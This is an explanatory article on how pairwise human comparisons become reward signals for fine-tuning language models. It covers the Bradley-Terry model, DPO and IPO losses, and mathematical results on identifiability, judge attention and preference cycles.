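# Pairwise comparisons as a reward signal for fine-tuning language models

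## How choices between two answers are turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Usually, a judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. This choice, which doesn't include a score, is called a pairwise comparison. But the training algorithm needs a numerical score for each answer, called the reward, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The judges' choices must therefore be converted into a function that assigns rewards to answers. The standard conversion uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and it works only as well as that model describes how the judges chose.

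### Why people compare answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports in a footnote that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores when asked for a number directly, although this would be simpler than using comparisons. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already found the same inconsistency when people judged video clips of simulated robots. They also tested both kinds of feedback without human judges, using a program that knew each clip's true score and supplied either that score or only which of two clips scored higher. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better even though they carry less information, probably because the true scores varied so much in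 size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

Another option is to have people write ideal answers and train the model to imitate them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that tone, harmlessness or creativity are hard to capture in a single correct response, and that comparing two drafts is often much easier than writing a perfect one. Lambert illustrates this in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one of the poems even though the task has no single correct answer.

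### A short history

The idea of deriving a scale from comparisons comes from psychology. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which deals with qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone supposed that an observer's reaction to the same specimen varies from one occasion to the next. The observer will therefore sometimes rank the worse of two nearly equal specimens higher, and how often this happens indicates how far apart they are. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone added that the law applies ideally to a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times. Data for language models look quite different. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labellers each and the rest, it seems, to one.

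Bradley and Terry's model has the same structure as the simplest case of Thurstone's, but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Ernst Zermelo had already used it for tournament results in the 1920s, and Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several of the different derivations people have found for the model and proves that, under plausible constraints, it maximises an explicit measure of simplicity.

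Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each pair. With 700 judgements, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true score, and 900 judgements, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach one of them to do backflips. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the language model GPT-2. Their labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text, and after 5,000 choices people preferred the tuned model's writing to the original's 86% of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the wide range of requests that customers typed into OpenAI's interface. Judges preferred answers from their InstructGPT model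 with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

These models are now obsolete, but the data format is still in use. In the 2026 lecture, Lambert reports that almost everyone still trains on pairs, reduced to one chosen and one rejected answer, and keeps any ratings separately.

### One comparison on its way through the pipeline

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The judge preferred GPT-4's answer.

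In a training pipeline, both answers normally come from the same model, which has already learned to imitate human-written demonstrations. This model is the starting point for the policy, the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy serves as the reference policy. Because the distribution spreads probability over many answers, sampling from it twice gives two different ones.

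Each comparison is stored as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. This does not record whether the judge objected to a factual error or liked a polite caveat, or whether the decision was close. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each reading by having their roughly 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Those pairs are far from independent, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together in one training step.

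That next model is the reward model, which takes a prompt with one answer and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that has a single output. The numbers are arbitrary until the model is trained on the triples.

In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy. It samples new answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model rather than human judges, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model had to predict the judges' preferences for answers they had never seen.

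### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links two numbers to one choice. Write r(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x, A)) turns the first form into the second. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, and the gap equals the log odds: the logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses.

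| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Odds of this choice | Probability of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 0.05 |

Score gaps add up, so the model's predictions for different pairs constrain each other. If A scores one point above B, and B one point above C, then A scores two points above C. A model that predicts judges will choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must therefore predict that they will choose A over C 88% of the time, even if their actual rate is different.

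The last column of the table comes from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For one triple in which the judge chose A, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that some papers write the same quantity as log(1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A))).

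Suppose an untrained reward model scores Zuma one point above Ramaphosa. It then gives the judge's actual choice, Ramaphosa, a probability of 27%, for a loss of 1.31. The gradient pushes the gap in Ramaphosa's favour, and its size is one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.73 here and 0.12 once Ramaphosa leads by two points. It never reaches zero, so a pair with a single label always pushes its gap wider. When judges disagree, their labels push in opposite directions. If a hundred people judged this pair and 73 chose Ramaphosa, the pushes would cancel at a gap of almost exactly 1. Where each pair has only one label, the gap is limited less precisely, by the parameters that all the pairs share and by developers usually going through the data only once.

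Liu and colleagues show that this procedure is logistic regression when the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent a prompt x and an answer y (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and η is the list of weights. The reward gap becomes η · [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)], so the regression takes differences between features as inputs and has no intercept. In practice, developers also train the layers that compute the features, so the features change along with the weights.

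The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the human-written demonstrations had an average reward of 0.

A reward model scores each answer separately, whereas a preference model takes two answers at once and returns the probability that the first wins. Any reward model can be turned into a preference model by applying σ to the difference between the two rewards, and Christiano and colleagues describe their fitted reward this way, as a predictor of choices. But not every preference model can be turned into a reward model. For ten answers to a prompt, a reward model assigns ten numbers, while a preference model assigns 45 probabilities, one for each pair, and these may not be consistent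 with any single set of rewards.

### From the reward to a new policy

Maximising the reward alone would be asking for trouble, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it was fitted to. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Writing π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

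The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts x and the answers y that the policy gives to them. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. A larger KL weight λ penalises the new policy more for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call this weight β in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and Liu and colleagues call it τ.

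For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task. Their labellers judged the style of a continuation, such as how happy it sounded, while the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues had already stated in 2019:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x).

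In words, take the reference probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(reward/λ), and normalise. Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for the reward cancels the reference policy, and the objective for each prompt becomes λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, so the objective is maximized when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_opt.

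To see the effect of λ, suppose the two answers about South Africa are the only ones possible, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the reward gap is 1. With λ = 1, the optimal policy names Ramaphosa 73% of the time, which is also how often judges would prefer that answer. This rises to 88% with λ = 0.5 and to more than 99.99% with λ = 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues used weights of 0.1 and 0.03 in their summarisation runs, so the policy can give an answer almost every time even when only a modest majority of judges prefer it.

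The policy therefore depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Two reward models that rank every answer identically can lead to different policies, and doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ.

PPO only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on a task with a known reward, where they could estimate the optimal result by sampling. After two million sampled continuations, the policy was still significantly short of that result. Longer training closed most of the gap.

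### Direct preference optimization

The formula for π_opt is no use as a direct recipe, because Z(x) runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues saw that a comparison never needs it. Write out the rearranged equation for A and for B, and subtract. The term λ log Z(x) is the same in both and drops out:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = λ log[π_opt(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − λ log[π_opt(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)].

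Now put this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy under training in place of the unknown optimum:

DPO loss = −log σ( λ log[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − λ log[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] ).

This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss uses only probabilities that language models already compute, so it needs no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training. The quantity λ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] serves as the reward.

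With λ = 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of A and halves that of B produces a gap of only 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that A wins. To reach 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of about 22,000. In a long answer, this requires only a small change per token, about 10% if spread over a hundred tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes).

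The gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the implied reward ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the language model could degenerate.

DPO removes the reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) distinguish two approximations in standard RLHF. The first replaces pairwise choices with one number per answer, and the second relies on a reward model to score answers unlike those in its data. They say DPO deals with the second but keeps the first. This slightly overstates what DPO does, because a policy trained on a fixed set of pairs must still handle prompts and answers outside that set.

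### What the conversion assumes

Both methods, with or without a reward model, assume several things about the judges. The first is that their preferences place each answer to a prompt on a single scale. According to Lambert, an answer's position on that scale has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste. The classic justification for using one number is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if maximising a single utility. Lambert thinks essentially none of those axioms hold in RLHF.

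The standard loss also treats all judges alike. A more general formula would be σ(κ · [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]), where the choice sharpness κ expresses how reliably a person picks the answer they value more. The standard loss uses κ = 1 and the same r for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences they had fitted were mostly those of their labellers, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and of the researchers who instructed them.

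In this model, the probability that a judge picks the lower-valued answer is σ(−gap), which depends only on the reward gap and not on the answers' length or how technical they are. At a gap of 5, this error should happen less than 1% of the time. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make some mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, even an answer with a much higher reward loses 5% of the time. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues give for InstructGPT does not account for random answers in this way.

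Finally, the rewards cannot represent preferences that form a loop. Because gaps between rewards add up, an answer that usually beats B must also usually beat everything that B usually beats. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by the same margin, the best-fitting rewards are three equal numbers, which wrongly imply that judges are indifferent between the answers.

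## Mathematical results: what comparisons reveal about a reward and what they leave open

Suppose that every answer has a true reward and that judges choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes. A property of the reward is identifiable if unlimited judgements of each pair would determine it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, stress that identifiability depends on the assumed model of human choice, not on the learning algorithm. If two rewards would produce the same choices, no algorithm can tell them apart.

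*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites proofs going back to 2004 that the standard method, maximum likelihood, recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. But those parameters are only gaps between rewards, on a scale set by how often judges make mistakes, and some uses of a reward need more information.

### Every prompt has its own zero point

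The loss depends only on the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt, so adding a shift c(x) to the rewards of all answers to a prompt x leaves it unchanged, even if the shift differs between prompts. For example, if two prompts have two answers each and the true rewards are (2, 1) on both, a reward model that outputs (2, 1) on the first prompt and (102, 101) on the second fits the data exactly as well as one that outputs (2, 1) on both.

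These shifts do not change the optimal policy when training uses a KL penalty. In the formula for that policy, adding c(x) to the reward multiplies exp(r(x, y)/λ) by exp(c(x)/λ). This factor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it also multiplies the normalising sum Z(x) and cancels.

The shift matters when rewards are compared across prompts. Suppose a developer builds a fine-tuning set by keeping every answer that scores above 50. With the shifted reward model, the filter keeps both answers to the second prompt, including the worse one, and discards both answers to the first. Sorting prompts by reward to find where a policy does badly fails for the same reason. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt still works. Comparing two policies' average rewards on the same prompts also works, because c(x) adds the same amount to both averages, but the comparison means little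 if the policies answer different prompts.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores for that prompt. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, has the same value for both answers and cancels when the regression takes differences. Its weight doesn't affect the loss, so the weight's final value depends on where training started and on any extra penalty on the weights. Subtracting one constant from all rewards, as Ouyang and colleagues did, cannot correct a shift that varies between prompts.

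*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for whether an ambiguity in the reward matters. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that would produce the same data also gives the same result in the intended use. For example, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the result of KL-regularised training, but it can change which responses pass a threshold filter.

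Skalse and colleagues' theorems concern agents that act over many steps, where judges compare whole sequences of actions. If judges can compare sequences with different starting points, only one constant remains undetermined for the entire task. A prompt is equivalent to a starting point. Judges of language models normally compare answers to the same prompt, so one constant per prompt remains undetermined. Skalse and colleagues also show that the comparisons determine the last constant if judges can compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, whose reward is zero by definition. For language models, asking judges whether an answer is good enough to send could play a similar role, provided that they apply the same standard to every prompt.

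The test gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how large a loss the ambiguity could cause. For each option, they find the largest loss under any reward that fits the data, then choose the option for which this loss is smallest. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 10, and comparisons show that A's reward is 1 higher than B's. A's reward could then be anything from 1 to 10. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 5.5, which could be wrong by up to 4.5, while the estimate of the gap between A and B is exact.

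### Judges' mistakes set the scale

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who never does. If A has the higher reward, a perfect judge picks it over B every time, whether the difference is 0.1 or 10, so the choices show only the order. An imperfect judge picks B fairly often when the difference is 0.1 and almost never when it is 10, so the frequency indicates the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for sequential tasks. Knox and colleagues add that error-free comparisons may not settle which behaviour is optimal, because an agent choosing between a safe, mediocre result and a gamble needs to know how much better the good outcome is.

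However, the sizes of the reward gaps depend heavily on how judges are assumed to make mistakes. Suppose judges choose A over B 94% of the time. Under the standard model, the gap in reward between A and B is the log odds of 94%, or 2.75. If judges answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the highest possible rate is 95%, and 94% implies a gap of about 4.5. Both assumptions put A ahead of B, but a policy trained with a KL penalty would treat the two gaps very differently. Even unlimited judgements of this pair could not show which gap is correct, because both are consistent with the same 94%.

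Even if the logistic curve is right, its steepness is unknown. The data determine only the product of the choice sharpness κ and the reward gap, so doubling every reward and halving κ leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The standard loss sets κ to 1, which makes the unit of reward depend on how often judges err. A reward gap of 1 is then the difference in quality at which judges pick the better answer 73% of the time.

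The value of κ therefore affects the trained policy even when the true gap and λ stay the same. Suppose the true gap is 2, the reference policy gives each answer half the time, and λ is 0.5. If the judges have κ = 1, they choose A 88% of the time, the fitted gap is 2, and the optimal policy gives A 98% of the time. Hurried judges with κ = 0.5 choose A only 73% of the time, so the fitted gap shrinks to 1 and the optimal policy gives A 88% of the time. The developer would have to halve λ to get the first policy back.

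Noisier judges shrink the reward gaps and weaken the update even when unlimited labels leave no doubt about which answer is better. A weaker update may be sensible when labels are few, because the better answer is then less certain. The shrinkage can also vary within a dataset. If judges are careful about cooking questions and careless about tax questions, the tax comparisons will change the policy less, and reward gaps on the two topics will no longer be comparable.

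All of this assumes that developers know how often each answer wins. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single choice shows only which option someone prefers, not how strongly: someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. Most language-model datasets have one label per pair, so information about strength has to come from how the reward model generalises between similar pairs.

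### Answers need a chain of comparisons

Suppose judges compare answer A with B and C with D, but never compare answers across the two pairs. The data then determine only the difference in reward within each pair. Adding 100 to the rewards of both C and D leaves the fit unchanged, but it changes the optimal policy even with a KL penalty, because the shift affects only some of the answers to the prompt. Depending on the shift, the optimal policy could give C or D almost always or almost never.

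Comparing B with C would solve the problem, because the gap between A and D would then be the sum of the gaps from A to B, B to C, and C to D. More generally, Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that if the comparisons connect all the answers, a set of scores that reproduces the log odds of every compared pair is unique up to one added constant. Scoring ten answers therefore requires comparing at least nine of the 45 possible pairs.

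*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, of which judges compare only the first two. The training loss then fixes the ratio between the first two answers' probabilities but doesn't constrain the third. If the target ratio is 2.7 to 1, a policy with probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0% has the same loss as one with 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%.

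Real datasets are full of such gaps. A prompt with one recorded pair has two connected answers and a vast number of unconnected ones. In practice, the model's shared parameters connect them, so a developer assumes that whatever made one answer better than another will do so elsewhere. In the weighted-sum version, the feature differences between compared answers must together cover every direction in which the features can vary, or the reward in any direction they miss is a guess.

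### When one answer wins every time

Now suppose A and B are compared three times, and A wins every time. No label favours B, so widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, and no finite gap minimises it. The same happens whenever the answers split into two groups and one group wins every comparison between them, because raising all the winning group's scores by the same amount always lowers the loss.

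The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when the population of judges is divided, and a single label is always unanimous. If judges would prefer A 80% of the time in the long run, three independent judgements will all favour A about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

For DPO this disables the KL penalty. The implied reward gap is λ · h, where

h = log[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − log[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

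measures how far training has moved the odds of A against B. Normally a larger λ means that a smaller change in the odds is enough to produce the required gap. But if the required gap is infinite, h must be infinite for every positive λ, and the probability of B goes to zero. Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair, in which one answer beat both others. DPO ended up always giving the winner, whatever the value of λ. In the opposite case, an answer that never wins ends up with a probability of zero.

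Training a separate reward model seems to offer some protection. Azar and colleagues argue that such models usually underfit one-sided labels because developers regularise them, so the gaps between rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the language model in the next stage. They don't measure the size of this effect. DPO trains no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although developers can stop training before the probabilities become extreme. Choosing when to stop is hard. According to Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, the loss on held-out comparisons is an unreliable guide because it is only loosely related to the quality of the model's answers.

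### Identity preference optimization

The remedy of Azar and colleagues is to change what the policy maximises. They begin with a general objective,

E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, the opponent y′ comes from a fixed comparison distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ converts probabilities into log odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the expected value of Ψ for an answer is its reward minus the average reward of its opponents. The subtracted amount is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the optimal policy is the one that RLHF and DPO aim at.

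The problem is that log odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Azar and colleagues therefore choose a Ψ that leaves the probability unchanged, which gives identity preference optimization (IPO). The reward of an answer becomes its Borda score w(y), the average probability that it beats an opponent drawn from μ. This score always lies between 0 and 1.

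With w as the reward, the usual formula for the optimal policy gives

h = [w(A) − w(B)] / λ.

Training can use the recorded choices in place of w(A) and w(B), which nobody knows in advance. Let I be 1 if the first answer of a pair won and 0 if it lost. Training then minimises the average of (h − I/λ)². Azar and colleagues prove that this has the same minimum as using the true difference in w, as long as both answers in each pair are independent draws from μ. This works because h is the difference between two terms, one for each answer. Each answer's labels, averaged over all its opponents, equal its win rate, so the errors in single labels cancel.

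Every comparison in which A beats B enters this loss twice, once in each order. In the order (A, B) the target for h is 1/λ. In the order (B, A) the target is 0. Adding the two terms gives

(h − 1/λ)² + h² = 2 · (h − 1/(2λ))² + constant,

so the loss for one comparison, apart from constants, is

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2λ))².

DPO keeps increasing h without limit, whereas IPO moves it towards 1/(2λ) and penalises overshooting as much as falling short. With λ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training should multiply the odds of the chosen answer by about 148. When judges disagree, the IPO loss is smallest at the average of the opposing targets. If A wins 73% of the time, 73% of the labels set the target at 1/(2λ) and 27% set it at −1/(2λ), which gives an average of 0.23/λ.

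The table shows how often the optimal policy gives A when A and B are the only possible answers and the reference policy and μ both give each answer half the time.

| λ | DPO, A wins 73% | DPO, A wins 100% | IPO, A wins 73% | IPO, A wins 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 100% | 50.6% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 73.0% | 100% | 55.7% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 90.9% | 99.3% |

One drawback of IPO is that it is not designed to recover the Bradley-Terry reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that IPO uses the average win probability as its reward instead. Once an answer beats nearly all its opponents, even a large improvement barely raises this reward.

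An answer's score also depends on its opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the IPO optimum that explicitly includes the distribution of compared answers. Suppose A's Bradley-Terry reward is 1 higher than B's and 3 higher than C's, so that A beats them 73% and 95% of the time. A's average win rate is 84% if B and C appear equally often and 93% if C appears nine times out of ten, although its Bradley-Terry reward is the same in both cases. As long as the Bradley-Terry model holds, different opponents cannot change the order of the answers' scores, but they change the gaps and therefore the policy. A dataset that pairs each prompt's best answer with its worst violates the condition that both answers are drawn independently.

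Another problem is that every comparison has the same target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that a margin of 1/(2λ) may be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. If the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one, multiplying the odds in favor of the chosen answer by 148 still leaves the rejected answer about seven times as likely. A KL penalty is partly meant to keep the model close to the reference policy, but here the rejected answer stays more likely even when every judge prefers the chosen one.

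Finally, h is a ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO, like DPO, keeps the ratio between two answers' probabilities close to its reference value but doesn't keep each probability close to its own. If both probabilities fell by 90%, h would stay the same, and the lost probability would go to answers that no judge has seen.

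A developer can also keep the Bradley-Terry reward and limit the reward gaps directly. Barla and colleagues assume that true rewards lie in a known range, which rules out infinite gaps. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them so that an answer becomes likely only if every policy makes it reasonably likely. Their guarantees cover finitely many prompts and answers, with no parameters shared between them. This approach suits a developer who trusts the Bradley-Terry model but worries about having too little data, while IPO makes more sense for someone who doubts the model.

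### Equal answers and missed differences

So far the judges have all had the same sharpness on every pair, and the only problem with a 50-50 split would be collecting enough labels to be sure of it. The split itself would mean that the answers were equally good. Xing drops this assumption. Judges have limited time, and some differences are harder to notice than others. One answer may contain a subtle error that takes ten minutes to find, while its length and tone are obvious at a glance. Xing's model is

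log odds = default + attention × reward gap.

The reward gap is the difference in reward that a judge would see after processing all the relevant information. Attention is a number, zero or greater, for how strongly this gap affects the choice. It can vary from pair to pair and acts as the choice sharpness for each comparison. The default covers influences that don't depend on the reward gap, such as the order of the answers or a preference for a familiar format.

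The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of thinking about it. Attention is defined there as the inverse of the cost of information. Xing says the theory motivates the formula for general use but implies it exactly only under special conditions.

Consider again the two answers about the South African president, and suppose Ramaphosa's true lead over Zuma is 4. A judge who knows the facts and has no default would choose Ramaphosa 98% of the time. With attention of 0.05, the log odds fall to 0.2 and the choice rate to 55%, just as if the answers were almost equally good. With attention of 0.25 and a default of −1, because the judge likes short answers, the log odds are exactly 0. The Bradley-Terry model would conclude that a correct answer and a false one are equally good. (An even split can also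 come from judges who firmly disagree with each other, which is a different problem.)

More labels of the same kind cannot separate these explanations. Take any set of rewards, including one that ranks every answer backwards, and any values for attention. Then set

default = observed log odds − attention × proposed reward gap

for each pair. The model now fits perfectly. This proof is almost too easy, because a separate default for every pair can absorb anything. Xing therefore also considers what happens if all defaults are zero. In that case, any rewards that put each compared pair in the order the majority chose will fit, with attention equal to the log odds divided by the proposed gap. Log odds of 1 could mean a gap of 1 with attention of 1, or a gap of 10 with attention of 0.1. The direction of each preference is identifiable and its size is not.

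A larger reward model would face the same ambiguity. A Bayesian prior would favour one explanation over another, but the labels could never correct it if it was wrong. If a developer ignores this ambiguity and fits a standard Bradley-Terry model, uneven attention can put the scores in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair.

Low attention also makes labels expensive. Suppose there is no default, attention is known, and the task is only to find out which of two answers is better. To keep the chance of error below ε, Xing proves that a developer needs at least

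4(1 − 2ε)² / (attention² × gap²)

labels. Halving attention therefore quadruples the minimum. In the example with a gap of 4, one label from a fully attentive judge is wrong less than 2% of the time. With attention of 0.05, an error rate of 5% requires at least 82 labels, and a simple majority vote would need about 270. If attention is zero, no number is enough.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is most informative about the reward gap when the choice is close to 50-50, which is a reason to collect more labels on such pairs. In Xing's model, the information in a label is also proportional to the square of attention. If a pair is evenly split because judges cannot see the difference, paying more judges of the same kind to label it adds very little information.

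Assumptions can supply some of the missing information. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the reward is again identifiable up to shift and scale. Showing each pair in both orders reverses the sign of a purely positional default, so averaging the two log odds removes it. A preference for a certain format or length is harder to remove. If each answer has a fixed amount of this appeal, the appeal becomes part of its fitted reward, and the data will look perfectly consistent.

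Other kinds of measurement can also narrow down the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity whenever each rules out rewards that the other does not, though they find that most common sources share similar ambiguities. Response times could indicate the strength of a preference, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing which of two preferences is stronger is enough to determine the reward up to shift and scale. But a slow response may reflect a difficult text as well as a weak preference, so inferring preference strength from response times requires further assumptions.

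The most direct approach is to raise judges' attention. Xing suggests looking for forms of assistance that demonstrably do this, especially for evenly split pairs where safety is at stake. A developer could give judges more time, a fact-checking tool or a list of possible errors for a sample of these pairs. If the assistance doesn't itself favour one answer, a split that moves well away from 50-50 is evidence that the judges had missed a difference. A split that stays near 50-50 is weaker evidence, because the answers may be equally good or the assistance may not have been enough.

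## Mathematical results: preferences that no single score can represent

The results so far assume that every answer has a true reward, and they concern how much of it the judges' choices reveal. But some sets of choices don't come from any reward. This can mean that no scores put the answers in the order most judges prefer, or that no scores make the Bradley-Terry formula give the right percentage for every pair. Matching the percentages is much harder, and it is often impossible even when scores can match the order.

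### Getting the order right

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no two answers are exactly tied, a score can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, a loop in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and so on back to A. To match such a loop, a score would have to rank A above itself. If there is no cycle, one can start from any answer and keep moving to one that beats it. This never leads back to an earlier answer, so it must end at an answer that beats all the others. That answer gets the highest score, and repeating the process with the remaining answers gives the other scores in descending order.

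This result holds for any model that gives the majority's choice the higher score, whether or not the model uses the logistic curve. No such model, including Bradley-Terry, can represent a cycle of majority preferences.

Checking groups of three answers is enough to detect a cycle, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose that in the shortest cycle A beats B, B beats the next answer, and so on to Z, which beats A. If Z beat B, leaving out A would give a shorter cycle. So B beats Z, and A, B and Z form a cycle of three.

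A cycle doesn't require a confused judge. Here are three judges with perfectly consistent rankings:

| Judge | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

If two out of three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, no single score can reproduce all three majorities, even though a reward function could represent each judge's own preferences.

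### Getting the percentages right

For exact percentages, Xing proves that a Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. The reward gaps around a loop, such as r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), always sum to zero, so log odds that equal those gaps must too. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, then every chain of comparisons between two answers gives the same total, so a developer can set one answer's reward to 0 and find any other answer's reward by adding up the log odds along a chain that connects them.

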